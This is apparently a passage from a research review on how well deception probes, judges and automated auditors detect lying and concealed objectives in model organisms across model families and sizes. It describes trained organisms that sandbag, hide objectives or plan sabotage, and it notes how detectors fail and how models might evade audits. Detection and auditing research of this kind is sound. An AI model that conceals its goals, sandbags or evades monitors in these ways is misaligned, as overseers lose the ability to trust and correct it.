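Most researchers avoid the problem by training a new probe for every model. Natarajan and colleagues studied which training choices matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the layer, the set of facts and the rule for choosing tokens. They then repeated this one experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

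| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Rule for choosing tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The wording of the prompts matters most on both models, so a team moving to a new base model should focus on that. The researchers compared prompts for particular kinds of deception only on Gemma, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same wording is best on both.

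On Gemma, the standard prompts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. Scores varied widely between datasets. The standard probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the system prompt can tell the model to lie about itself, and 0.374, worse than chance, on a dataset where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows.

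With the standard prompts, the probe also scored only 0.518 on sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe in the original Llama 3.3 70B study had an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets that included sandbagging. The change of base model may explain the gap, but Gemma 2 9B is also much smaller, and each model wrote its own answers, so the two probes were not tested on the same text.

Cooney and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They had models answer trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, and trained separate detectors for each model. They also tried replacing the original training data with Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. With this data, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. The new data helped on 10 of the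 32 models they list, hurt on 19 and made no difference on 3.

The new data had opposite effects even on closely related models. It raised the score on Qwen3.6 27B from 0.84 to 0.92 but lowered it on Qwen3.5 27B from 0.95 to 0.82. It also lowered the score on Gemma 2 9B, the model on which Natarajan and colleagues did most of their work, and raised it on Llama 3.3 70B. Comparing the two training sets on one model would have given a team little idea which was better on another.

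The ranking of whole methods also changes from model to model. The table gives balanced accuracies for six models, five of them similar in size. The follow-up probe reads the model's activations while it answers a question about whether it just lied. The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions unrelated to the lie. The judge is another language model, which reads the answer and any written reasoning but not the system prompt.

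| Model | Original probe | Follow-up probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the original probe beats the judge by 31 points, but on Gemma 4 31B and all three Qwen models, the judge does best. The results probably differ because Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 don't write out their reasoning, so the judge has only a false answer to a trivia question to evaluate. A comparison of probes and judges on Llama 3.3 alone would therefore be misleading for most current models.

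The follow-up probe scores higher than the original on Qwen3.6 but 27 points lower on Gemma 4. With about 5,000 answers per model, sampling noise can't explain gaps that large, though random variation in probe training might explain part of them. The original probe's scores also vary as much within the Qwen family (0.74 to 0.95) as between families, so validating a probe on one Qwen model gives fairly little evidence of how well it will work on the next.

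### Liars' Bench: the same lies on four families

The trivia test covers one broad kind of lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects several kinds from Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Kretschmar and colleagues found that existing detectors, including the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. The detectors did worst where the text alone doesn't reveal the lie.

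Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used the benchmark to train new probes for each of the four models. The training lies were wrong answers to true-or-false questions, given after a system prompt told the model to deceive. An answer counted as honest if the model ignored that instruction and told the truth. The researchers withheld the system prompt from the probe, but the activations came from a model that had read it. With 3,000 answers for training, the average AUROCs were as follows:

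| What the probe can read | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer text | 0.798 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.855 |
| Plus output probabilities | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Plus one layer near the output | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Plus five deeper layers | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

For this kind of lie, the method works on all four model families. It also takes little compute to repeat, since running the answers through all four models to record their activations took 2.4 GPU-hours, far less than training an activation oracle or an introspection adapter. A plain logistic regression did about as well as the small neural networks in the table.

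The probe's scores differ more between model families when the auditor has fewer training answers and layers. With only 100 training answers and one layer, the probe scored 0.983 on Qwen and 0.849 on Mistral. Mistral was the only model on which deeper layers made a clear difference at every amount of training data. Goyal and colleagues warn that if regulators use one model to decide how much access auditors need, the resulting rules could be wrong for other models.

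Changing the kind of lie reduced the probes' performance much more than changing the model family did. When the researchers applied the finished probes to other kinds of lies from the same model, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a user who states a harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks an answer it doesn't believe. The Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47 on this test. More training data made the Mistral probe worse at it and the Qwen probe better, so how much data to collect may also depend on the model.

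Some of the low scores may come from bad labels. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama answers in this harmful-question test, it disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. But Natarajan and colleagues found similar gaps between datasets on Gemma 2 9B, and Yoo and Skapars (2026) found them on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Yoo and Skapars recovered much of the loss by restricting the probe to a few broad directions in the activations, chosen with the help of a language model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found failures to transfer between kinds of deception at all four model sizes it tested.

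A comparison across families is also incomplete because the models don't all tell the same lies. Kretschmar and colleagues left Gemma out of the harmful-question tests because it produced fewer than 100 lies. They left Mistral and Qwen out of the test about self-descriptions because neither described itself consistently enough to have a view it could lie about. Of the four models, only Llama appears in every test that Goyal and colleagues used.

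### Probes on trained organisms

All the comparisons so far use prompted lies. Auditors are more interested in models that lie because of their training, and there is little evidence from different families on those. *Liars' Bench* comes closest to a direct test. It includes one organism that hides its knowledge of the user's gender and another that does badly on reading questions when given a trigger phrase. Both were built on all four of the benchmark's base models. Kretschmar and colleagues tested detectors, including the original probe, on both trained and prompted lies, and many of the scores across the benchmark were near chance.

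Low scores on such organisms are hard to interpret, though. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open organisms, including these, and found limited evidence that the models believe the opposite of what they say. One of the benchmark's gender organisms, trained to believe the user is a man, acted on that belief in only 49% of new situations.

Later tests of probes on organisms use only one model family. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms, all built on Qwen3.5 27B or Qwen3.6 27B, that deny a hidden behaviour such as inventing citations or doing badly on maths questions in English. The eight organisms in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) are all built on Qwen3.6 27B. Goyal and colleagues compared four families, but they used only the prompted lies from *Liars' Bench*.

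The results on Qwen show why testing a probe on prompted lies can't replace testing it on trained ones. The original probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the organisms, even though Cooney and colleagues retrained it for each organism. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still scored many lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold was poorly placed to separate them. If it flagged 1% of honest answers, as intended, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of the lies.

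The original probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.5 when the researchers prompted Qwen3.5 27B to hide the user's gender, so training the lie into the model isn't the only cause of the probe's poor performance. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model but had a median of 0.65 on the trained organisms, so fine-tuning does seem to have hurt that probe. With a much larger training set and a more complex probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of their eight organisms. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues. A low score from one probe therefore doesn't show that the base model or the organism is hard to probe.

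Changing the base model can also change whether the organism lies at all. One of the organisms modelled on AuditBench lied reliably when built on Qwen3.6 27B, but so inconsistently on Qwen3.5 27B that Cooney and colleagues had to drop it. The organisms trained to believe that the user is a man or a woman acted on that belief in 78% of new situations on Qwen3.6 and 60% on Qwen3.5. A probe that detects no lie may be correct if the organism has only learned to recite a denial.

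Cooney and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.3 70B may be a poor judge of its own behaviour and that an organism built on it may not know about its hidden objective. When they asked the unmodified model about four hidden behaviours from AuditBench, with 40 questions for each, it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the two Qwen models. If Llama organisms don't know about their objectives, a probe could score worse on them than on Qwen organisms even if it detects lies equally well in both.

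## Do auditing methods work better or worse on larger models?

The two Qwen models that rarely made false confessions have less than half the parameters of Llama 3.3 70B, so a larger model isn't always better at describing itself. Auditors still need to know how size affects their methods, because the models that companies deploy may be far larger than most model organisms. In the published experiments, auditing methods usually do worst on the smallest models. But researchers have measured this mainly on lies they instructed models to tell and on behaviours the models weren't trained to conceal.

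A larger model may be easier to audit because it could represent its own behaviour more clearly and describe it better when asked. Cooney and colleagues think models probably encode whether their current output is honest, and they take their results as some evidence that this information becomes easier to read as models become more capable.

A larger model might also be better at hiding from auditors, either by recognising an audit and behaving well until it is over or by keeping its plans out of its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to measure evaluation awareness in the Phi-3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families. The scores rose with size along a rough power law, so each doubling in size raised them by about the same percentage.

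That result fits both expectations. A high probe score may mean that the model represents more clearly that it is being tested, but it also means that an auditor can read this from the activations. The result doesn't show whether larger models use this information to hide anything.

### Introspection adapters at three sizes

*Introspection Adapters* improved on an earlier method in three ways, and the researchers consider the move to larger models the most important. They tested the effect of size on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter, an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its training, on the same five categories of organisms: backdoors, quirks, simple decision rules, harmful roleplay and benign roleplay. They then tested it on organisms from those categories with behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data.

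With an adapter, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without one, it stayed below 10% at every size, so a team that only asked the models direct questions would have found no benefit from size.

These organisms were not trained to conceal their behaviour, and they resembled the ones the adapter had learned from. AuditBench organisms differ in both respects, and the rate for Qwen3-14B on them was only about 10%. AuditBench has no organisms at 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, so this experiment can't show whether size helps with concealed behaviours.

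Some of the improvement may also come from larger models' greater general ability. A model with 0.6 billion parameters may learn a behaviour less firmly or be less able to describe it clearly. Neither problem is likely to matter much between 14 and 70 billion parameters.

The trend can't continue at the same pace for long anyway. Between the smallest and largest models, the rate rose by

(77.3 − 37.7) / log₁₀(14 / 0.6) ≈ 29 points

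for each tenfold increase in size. At that pace it would reach 100% at about 85 billion parameters. It has to level off somewhere, and three sizes are too few to show where.

### Deception probes from 1 to 27 billion parameters

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compares four sizes of Gemma 3, whose architecture changes little between sizes. The researcher had each model answer 1,000 factual questions twice, once under a system prompt to be honest and once under a prompt to give false answers, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. The researcher also tested whether a classifier could distinguish them using only the text of the answers.

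The table gives AUROCs. The text-only scores are the probe scores minus the published gains, and the last column averages the six published transfer scores between three kinds of deception.

| Gemma 3 | Probe | Gain over text | Text only | Probe, unfamiliar styles | Probe, other kinds of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.442 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.53 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.446 | 0.552 | 0.759 | 0.55 |
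| 12B | 0.999 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.609 | 0.58 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.485 | 0.42 |

The gain rises because the text classifier gets worse as models get larger, going from slightly above chance to slightly below it. The probe is already almost perfect at 1 billion parameters, so it has little room to improve. The researcher takes the rising gain as a sign that deception in larger models is less and less visible in their text, but acknowledges that a below-chance baseline inflates the gain. If we count the two below-chance baselines as 0.5, the gain rises only to 0.50 instead of 0.522.

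Even the remaining increase could be noise. With a test set of 400 answers, half of them honest, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.03, so all four text scores are within about two standard errors of chance.

The labels have a more serious problem. In 29 to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite being told to lie. When the researcher separated these from the confirmed lies, the probe did equally well on both. On the 27B model, it scored 1.000 on the confirmed lies and 0.998 on the others. The probe therefore seems to detect that the model has been told to lie, whether or not it obeys, so the near-perfect scores are little evidence of how well the probe detects lies at any model size.

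The researcher also had the models answer in eight unfamiliar styles, such as those of a pirate or a robot. The probe did best on the 4B model and fell to chance on the 27B model. The paper attributes this to larger models following the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues the probe had learned.

In a second experiment, the researcher added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. It averaged 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. The paper concludes that narrow training data caused the entire decline on larger models.

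The choice of layer seems to have mattered more than the added training. On the same four test styles, the 27B probe without the added training averaged 0.485 in the first experiment and 0.921 in the second. According to the paper, these averages differ because the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27. Training on the added styles only raised the average from 0.921 to 0.983. A team that had tested only layer 27 could have mistaken the effect of a poor layer choice for an effect of model size.

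Testing only a few model sizes can suggest the wrong trend. Average transfer between kinds of deception rises slightly from 1 to 12 billion parameters, but drops below chance at 27 billion.

### Probes on much larger open models

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on nine models from three families: Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The largest Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The researchers trained four probe designs on a large set of transcripts in which a model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do a second one.

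Every probe scored far lower on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models than on the larger ones. Almost every probe improved with size in both families, and most had AUROCs above 0.90 on the largest models.

The small models may have had trouble with the test itself. The probes read the model's activations at its answer to a follow-up question about what it had just done. Changing the wording of that question moved a probe's AUROC by as much as 0.33 on Qwen3.5 2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters. A model also has to detect that a statement contradicts the conversation before its activations can reflect this, and a 2B model may be unable to do so in a long transcript.

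In another test, the researchers gave models a hint that pushed them to change an answer they had consistently given. The most complex probe already scored close to perfect on Qwen3.5 9B, so its score could hardly rise on the larger Qwen models. From this result, the method seems more likely to need a minimum model size than to improve steadily with scale.

The minimum model size also depends on how hard the test is. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* cites earlier work by Boxo, Socha and colleagues in which probes were close to chance on 1.5B Qwen models and reached 0.8 to 0.9 on 7B to 14B models. But its own probe scored 0.999 on Gemma 3 1B in a test that only required detecting an instruction to lie.

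Probe design starts to matter at the top of the size range. The four designs scored within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 the simplest scored 0.89 and the two that read many tokens and layers together scored 0.98. Someone who used only the simplest probe might conclude that Kimi K3 hides its misbehaviour better than other models.

### More capable models or larger ones?

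Cooney and colleagues ran a broader test of four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four did better on more capable models when the researchers prompted the models to lie. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the model's capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship between them.

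The researchers measured capability, which is not the same as size, with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score. Llama 3.3 70B, the most popular base for large model organisms, is one of the weaker models in the study by this measure. It scores 14, the same as Qwen3 4B, while the newer Qwen3.5 4B scores 27.

Within a single family, the effect of size is less regular. These are the balanced accuracies for ten of the models:

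| Model | Original probe | Follow-up probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
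| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

On Qwen3, the original probe improves by 23 points between 4 and 14 billion parameters, then falls by 13 points at 32 billion. On Gemma 4, the original probe does best on the largest model, while the follow-up probe does worst there. A team that used only one of these probes could conclude either that probes work better on larger models or that they work worse.

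The judge, which reads the model's written reasoning, is the only detector in the table that never does worse on a larger model of the same family. It is also the detector that would be weakened most if larger models concealed their lies better. The researchers did not tell the models to keep their lies out of their reasoning, and they warn that this kind of monitoring may become harder if more capable models learn to control what they write there.

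A model's generation can matter more than its size. The original probe scores 0.89 on Qwen3.5 4B and 0.74 on Qwen3 32B, an older model eight times as large. It also scores 0.89 on Kimi K2.5, which has about 250 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5 4B.

### What else changes with size

Many recent models have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number used for each token. Qwen3.5 27B uses all its parameters for every token, so it does more computation per token than Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion. Nobody knows which number matters more for auditing. In the hint test, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detection was weakest on the two models that used the fewest parameters per token.

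The lies also change with model size, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that each model could answer correctly when it had no reason to lie. This filter is sensible, since a model can't lie about something it doesn't know, but it means larger models were probably lying about harder questions.

Larger models may also lie less when nothing prompts them to. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception on ordinary prompts that didn't ask for it, and among open models the scores tended to fall with size. Newer versions didn't consistently score higher or lower than older ones. Qwen3 models tended to score lower than Qwen2.5 models, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-4o. If a larger model tells fewer lies, researchers have fewer examples to test a detector on, and those examples may not be typical of a smaller model's lies.

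An auditing method may need different settings at different model sizes, which can also look like a trend with size. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, the auditor trains part of a model on a suspected behaviour. The best share of parameters to train was 3 to 10% for most behaviours on Qwen3-8B, 10 to 20% on the AuditBench copies of Qwen3-14B, and 15 to 25% on Gemma 3 27B.

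Larger models don't necessarily need a larger share of their parameters to be trained. 5% was enough on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Training 5% of the parameters on this behaviour had 64% of the effect of full training, while there was no effect from training on two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have. The behaviours, the number of training examples and the models used for comparison also differed between these experiments. On Gemma, 5% was enough when the researchers compared the suspected behaviour with other behaviours instead of with other models.

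### Concealed behaviours at several sizes

To find out whether size makes concealed behaviour harder to detect, researchers would have to implant the same behaviour in several sizes of one model family, train every organism to conceal it in the same way, and audit them all. No published study seems to have done this.

Minder and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of size on auditing when they implanted false facts in two models from one family, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B. They found no clear effect of the base model on their agents' grades, but a false fact that a model readily repeats is not a concealed behaviour. AuditBench has concealed behaviours at 14 and 70 billion parameters, but its smaller organisms are built on Qwen and its larger ones on Llama, so family and size change together. A size comparison would also need to use the same training recipe at each size, because Sheshadri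 and colleagues found that audit success on Llama alone varied greatly with the recipe.

No open model organism with an implanted behaviour seems to exceed 100 billion parameters. The largest open base model in the survey by Cooney and colleagues is Qwen2.5 72B. The organisms they trained have 27 billion parameters, and they describe the effect of scale on trained lying as an open question.

Their results give a good reason not to use prompted lies to answer the question about size. Across all the models they list, from Gemma 4 E2B to Kimi K2.6, the original probe's balanced accuracy on prompted lies ranges from 0.64 to 0.95, a spread of 31 points. On the same two Qwen bases, its median was 33 points lower on trained organisms than on prompted lies. How a model came to lie therefore made about as much difference as the entire range of models, and a modest benefit from size could easily disappear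 on trained organisms.

The best evidence on trained-in behaviour above 100 billion parameters comes from models that were not built as model organisms. Models from Chinese developers often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their four probes on such answers from six models, including the largest Qwen3.5 model, none of which had been instructed to lie. All four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

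This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than auditing a model that is trying to hide something. It included only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which leaves out the subtle cases. False answers that repeat a government's position may also differ from truthful ones in tone and content, and a probe could pick up on those differences. The judge's ratings could show only that an answer was false, not that the model knew it was false. The larger Qwen models also gave fewer false answers, so the behaviour being tested was not equally strong in every model.

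At least one white-box tool is already available for models of this size. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by the research organisation Transluce on activation oracles for trillion-parameter models. Testing such an oracle on a concealed behaviour would require a model organism more than ten times the size of any in the survey.

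## What do results on open-weight organisms say about closed frontier models?

Companies can build organisms from their own closed models of any size, and Anthropic has done so several times since 2025. One of these organisms has a close copy built on Llama 3.3 70B. The two are probably the best-matched pair of closed and open organisms, but they differ in more than their base model.

### One hidden objective on Claude and Llama

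The original organism comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it began to exploit ones they had left out. The only link between these behaviours is the belief that reward models like them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

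Four teams who knew nothing about the training then audited the model. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. Only the three teams with access to the training data answered correctly.

That access seems to have mattered more than any single tool. A small part of the data described the supposed errors, and a team that found it could read the full list or ask the model for it. One researcher on the best-performing team found this data in 90 minutes by prompting the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looking through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. The organisers later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence worked equally well.

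The autoencoder did have an advantage in explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. A search for the recipe returned only other recipes. But some of the features active during the answer were about reward-model errors, and the researchers could switch these on and off to show that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the same documents to train the Llama copy, but much of the rest was different:

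| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Errors used in training / held out | 47 / 5 | 46 / 5 |
| Training to exploit the errors | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Concealment training | Alongside the training to exploit errors | Separate final stage, using an automated red team |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trained on the organism's own activations and data | Goodfire's, trained on the unmodified Llama |
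| User sampling reveals the reward-model errors | 1.2% of samples | Near zero |
| Third-person sampling reveals them | 11.4% of samples | Near zero |
| Human auditing game | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | None |

In third-person sampling, the auditor writes the start of a text about an assistant that behaves strangely and lets the model complete the explanation. In the table, this revealed the objective in the Claude organism but not in the fully trained Llama organism. Both sampling techniques did reveal the objective in the Llama organism before its final stage of training, which taught it to conceal the objective. The base model was the same before and after that stage, so the concealment training must have made the difference. The Claude organism may have revealed more only because its concealment training was different.

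The user-sampling gap may not even be real. The researchers took 100 samples with each technique. If the Llama organism leaked at Claude's rate of 1.2%, the chance of seeing no leaks at all would be

0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 30%.

For third-person sampling, the same calculation gives less than one in 100,000, so luck can't explain that gap.

The autoencoder results are also hard to compare. On Llama, one feature was active when the organism exploited a reward-model error, for example by adding a film recommendation, and when it processed the training documents. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective. The Claude autoencoder was trained on the organism's own data, which probably made it more likely to contain a feature specific to reward-model errors.

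Later, *Introspection Adapters* tested its method on the Llama copy. The organism's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter attached, and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour the organism had not been directly trained to show. But none of the answers stated that the organism was trying to get high reward-model scores, so the method would have failed the Claude game, which required the root cause as well as the list of behaviours. The adapter fits only Llama 3.3 70B, so nobody can run the same test on the Claude original.

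### Automated auditors on Claude organisms

In July 2025, Anthropic had an investigator agent play the Claude version of the game. The agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

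Combining the findings probably lost some correct answers. If each agent succeeds independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is already

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%.

With ten agents it would be 75%.

The 42% isn't directly comparable to the scores in AuditBench, where the investigator's success rate on Llama organisms ranged from 22.3% to 58.0% depending on its tools. AuditBench's investigator had no training data to search. Anthropic also developed its agent on the same organism it used for the test, which may have inflated the 42%.

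The most useful tools also differed. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning on the Claude organism, while automated versions of prompting techniques worked best on AuditBench. The different base model could explain this, but so could the Claude auditors' two advantages, access to the training data and to an autoencoder fitted to the organism.

Anthropic tested two other agents on models with implanted behaviours. The first builds a test for a behaviour a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The second holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, although a person had to review many transcripts to identify them.

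The closest published test of a production audit is the saboteur experiment from January 2026. Treutlein and colleagues built the saboteurs on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, then ran a lighter version of the company's usual audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 instructions, and a researcher who does a similar job in the real audits had two hours to judge five models. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

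Working alone, the agent reported only one of the three. It had usually flagged the sabotage in its summaries of single transcripts, but it lost this evidence when combining thousands of summaries into one report. A model organism built on any base model could expose this kind of weakness, because the problem is in how the auditor handles its evidence.

The saboteurs also differ from AuditBench's Llama organisms in their training data. Their own base model wrote their training transcripts under instructions to sabotage Anthropic, whereas Claude wrote the text used to train the Llama organisms. When prompted with "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may be subliminal learning, which Szablewski and colleagues avoided by using teacher and student models with different bases. Organisms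 that a company builds from its own models may therefore reveal their hidden behavior in ways that open organisms trained on Claude's writing don't.

### Lie detection on Claude

There are more matched pairs for lie detection. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods in five settings, all on Claude models. The last column of the table lists similar work on Llama 3.3 70B.

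| Setting | Claude model | How the model comes to lie | Llama 3.3 70B counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Sonnet 3.7, as released | The user's question implies a harmful purpose | Harmful-question test in *Liars' Bench* |
| MASK | Sonnet 3.7, as released | A system prompt gives it a role with a reason to lie | None needed, as the prompts are public |
| Password lock | Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | It imitates a weaker model at maths unless it sees a password | The UK AI Security Institute's sandbaggers |
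| Secret constraint | Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | It obeys an encoded instruction and denies doing so | The Base64 organism from Cywiński and colleagues |
| Hidden objective | Haiku 3.5, fine-tuned | It denies its aim of pleasing reward models | The copy described above |

Only three of the five settings use organisms in the usual sense. The other two use lies the released model already tells when given certain prompts, so the results don't depend entirely on implanted behaviour.

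Asking a model whether its own statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, asking the same question of a version of the model with extra honesty training, reached 0.88. Probes and steering towards honesty did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. In a separate test of ways to make the models lie less, honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%.

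Some of these results agree with those from open models. Steering towards honesty also did badly in AuditBench, where the investigator did worse with it than with chat alone. Probes trained on other lies scored near chance on the harmful-question test with Llama and Mistral. This is modest evidence that methods that do badly on Llama also do badly on Claude.

The success of simply asking the model may be less likely to carry over, because the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B often confessed falsely in the tests by Cooney and colleagues. Someone who had tested this method only on Llama might have dismissed it too early.

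Claude's self-accusations can also be false. In the password setting, Wang and colleagues had the model write the user's reply to its own maths solutions. In these replies, the user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions but also to 40% of the correct ones, a balanced accuracy of about 69%. Wang and colleagues also note that their organisms had learned to lie but not to defend the lies when the organisms were used as lie detectors. A model that lied more consistently could be harder to catch this way.

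Even with a closed model, it can be unclear whether an organism is lying. Cooney and colleagues note in their LessWrong post that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt about their password-locked Claude, which gets the maths wrong in every context without the password. They have some evidence that it recognises its errors, including an AUROC of 0.87 when they quoted its solutions back to it and asked whether the solutions contained false statements.

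### Audits of production models

Automated auditing of production models relies heavily on Petri, which was only one of the investigator's tools in AuditBench. Anthropic used automated auditing agents for its Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards, the reports that accompany its model releases. It then released Petri as an open-source tool in October 2025, after the UK AI Security Institute had used an early version in its own tests of Sonnet 4.5.

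Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a tool in which a researcher writes short instructions for a scenario, an auditor model acts it out with the target over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can simulate tools and go back to an earlier point to try something else. Petri doesn't require the target's weights, so an outsider can run it on any developer's closed model.

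Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, results for newer frontier models, and more realistic tests that models are less likely to recognise. The current version, 3.0, separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. Petri can now also run a target inside the software that would surround it in real use. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would trust the results as neutral.

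The main audit in Anthropic's system cards is much larger than an AuditBench run. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. The investigator can prefill the target's answers and make the target write as someone other than the assistant. Researchers had already tried both techniques on the hidden-objective organism, so production audits now use techniques tested on organisms.

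Anthropic reported the following results in 2026:

- In February, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic included two white-box methods. It repeated the behavioural audit while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, and it used model diffing.
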